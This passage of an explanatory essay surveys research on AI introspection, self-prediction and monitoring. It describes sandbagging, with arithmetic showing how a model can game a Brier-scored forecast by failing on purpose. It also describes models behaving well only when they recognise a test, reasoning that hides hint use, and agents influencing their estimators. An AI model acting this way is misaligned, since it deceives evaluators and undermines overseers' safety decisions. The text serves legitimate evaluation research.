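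*Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that such comparisons can miss inside information that a model does have about itself. Different models often get the same questions right and wrong, so an outside model can predict another's errors from its own difficulties. Questions on which the models differ would make a fairer test.

There is also evidence for privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict the first models' behavior. The predictions got worse when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The survey concludes that the overall evidence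 is mixed.

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

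Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, pointed out that a model could pass this test by noticing that anything was unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's models are not accessible outside Anthropic, so they tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both detected injections much as Claude had, but they often reported the odd prompts as injections too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell altered prompts from injections, so in SAIL-ON's terms they could detect a change but not characterize it.

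Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. They conclude that existing tests don't establish that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

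An operator can learn how often a model repairs software correctly from a good record and an outside estimator, without relying on any privileged access the model may have to itself. Whether the model has such access matters more for things that never appear in the record, such as a goal it has not yet had an opportunity to pursue.

### When a system can influence its own score

Apollo Research has observed models underperforming on purpose in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a model can get perfect scores on CAML's measures.

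Suppose a model can solve 90% of a certain kind of task, but in tests it solves 40% and predicts 40%. Its fidelity is excellent because the forecast matches the results, and its correctness is excellent too if it uses the same approaches in every test and predicts them. It also reliably meets a requirement of 35%. The evaluators have measured its performance, which is weak evidence of its competence if it was not trying.

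The mistake would also be more dangerous here than in CAML's military examples. A commander who reads that a vehicle drives badly in snow will be careful with it in snow. But if a model appears to be bad at cyberattacks when evaluators test it, its developers will probably use fewer safeguards.

Coverage fails for a different reason. The model's performance depends on whether it is being tested, and that condition is the same in every test, so no analysis of the test records can reveal the dependence. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was at the far right of every training level.

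A system that controls its own results can also exploit the Brier score, which encourages honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't influence the outcome. An agent with a 60% chance of success that tries its best and forecasts 60% has an expected score of 0.24. If it forecasts 0% and then fails on purpose, it gets a perfect score of 0.

Hathidara's training avoids this because the agent also earns a point for success. Leaving aside some smaller terms in the reward, an agent with chance p that tries and forecasts honestly expects

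p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

points, or 1.36 when p is 0.6. Failing on purpose earns it only 1 point. But if the forecast counted three times as much as success, trying would earn 2.88 points and failing on purpose would earn 3. Engineers who train a system to describe itself accurately therefore have to check that it can't earn more by making its performance fit the description.

### Why better self-knowledge cuts both ways

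A model that can predict its failures can decline a task, ask for help or pass the work to a stronger system. The same ability also helps a model that is working against its operators. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. One failed step can expose the attack, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more dangerous.

Sandbagging takes self-knowledge too, because a model aiming for a particular score has to predict which questions it could answer. Suppose it aims for 40 out of 100 and predicts it can solve 80 of the questions, but can solve only 60 of those 80. If it makes an honest attempt at 40 of the 80, it will solve only about 30. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot substantially and that evaluators could probably detect this. Training a model to forecast better helps its operator, but it also removes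 this sign of sandbagging.

A model can have information about its situation as well as its abilities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate of such behavior had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers weakened the part of its internal activity that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher, because the change only partly suppressed this awareness, or lower, because altering a model's activations can affect its behavior in other ways.

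The label "self-aware" is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is safe. Lindsey expects that introspection could make models more transparent to their users and, more speculatively, better at deception. Which of these happens depends on what a model is trying to do, and we can't learn that from a forecast of whether it will succeed.

### Looking inside instead of asking

One way to check a self-report is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this reasoning can be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned doing so in only a minority of cases.

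Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in some newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to read a model's internal activity directly.

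BAE's CAML system already did a simple version of this when it checked its network's activity for patterns that didn't fit the conditions. But that network performed one task, under conditions its engineers could list, while a language model's activity can represent almost anything people write about.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate this activity into ordinary text. Their method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

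1. One model receives a list of activations and writes a description in words.
2. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents equipped with the method did better than those without it.

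However, the descriptions are another model's reports about the model under study, not a direct view of its thoughts, and they can be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require a description to be true as a person would read it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. The descriptions have an important advantage over a self-report because the model under study doesn't choose the words.

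Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors for its working systems. Lindsey's December 2026 update describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) raises similar concerns about monitoring in general, noting that many techniques are new, their effectiveness is poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

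### CAML practices that still apply

Several CAML practices suit language models well, including judging a system against a standard set outside it. For software, this could be a set of tests that the model can't see or change, so that its own assessment of its work doesn't affect the result. The standard should measure what the user wants, because a model that learns to pass a flawed test can accurately report that it passed without having done what the user wanted.

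Evaluators can also score a model's forecasts of its own success over many tasks. They should compare its score with that of a forecaster who knows only the model's past success rate, because even GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than that. The forecasts should also come from tasks like the ones the model will do. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 percentage points on the easier terminal tasks and by 41 on the harder ones, so a correction fitted to the easier tasks would have left some of the error on the harder ones.

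CAML's separate estimators may be the program's most useful idea for alignment. A separate estimator isn't judging its own performance, and developers can keep its forecasts out of the rewards that train the agent. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes one that learned from records of right and wrong answers. On exam questions, its calibration error was at most 0.02 for the two models whose correctness it forecast. But if the agent can learn which forecasts lead to more work or less supervision, it has a reason to influence the estimator, so developers have to enforce the separation like any other security measure.

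Using a second language model doesn't by itself make the estimate independent. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict the outcomes of tasks before the work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. In both cases, an operator who trusted the models whenever they agreed would have been wrong most of the time.

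Deception in the training data also misleads separate estimators. If a model holds back in tests and solves only 40% of its tasks, an estimator trained only on those tests will forecast 40%. The data should therefore include results from ordinary use, labeled as such, so that evaluators can compare the two. They could then notice that the model solves 90% of similar tasks in ordinary use, but only after people had begun to rely on it. Abilities that a model should never use, such as attacking a power grid, have no results from ordinary use, so evaluators have to depend on tests and on whatever they can learn from the model's internal activity.
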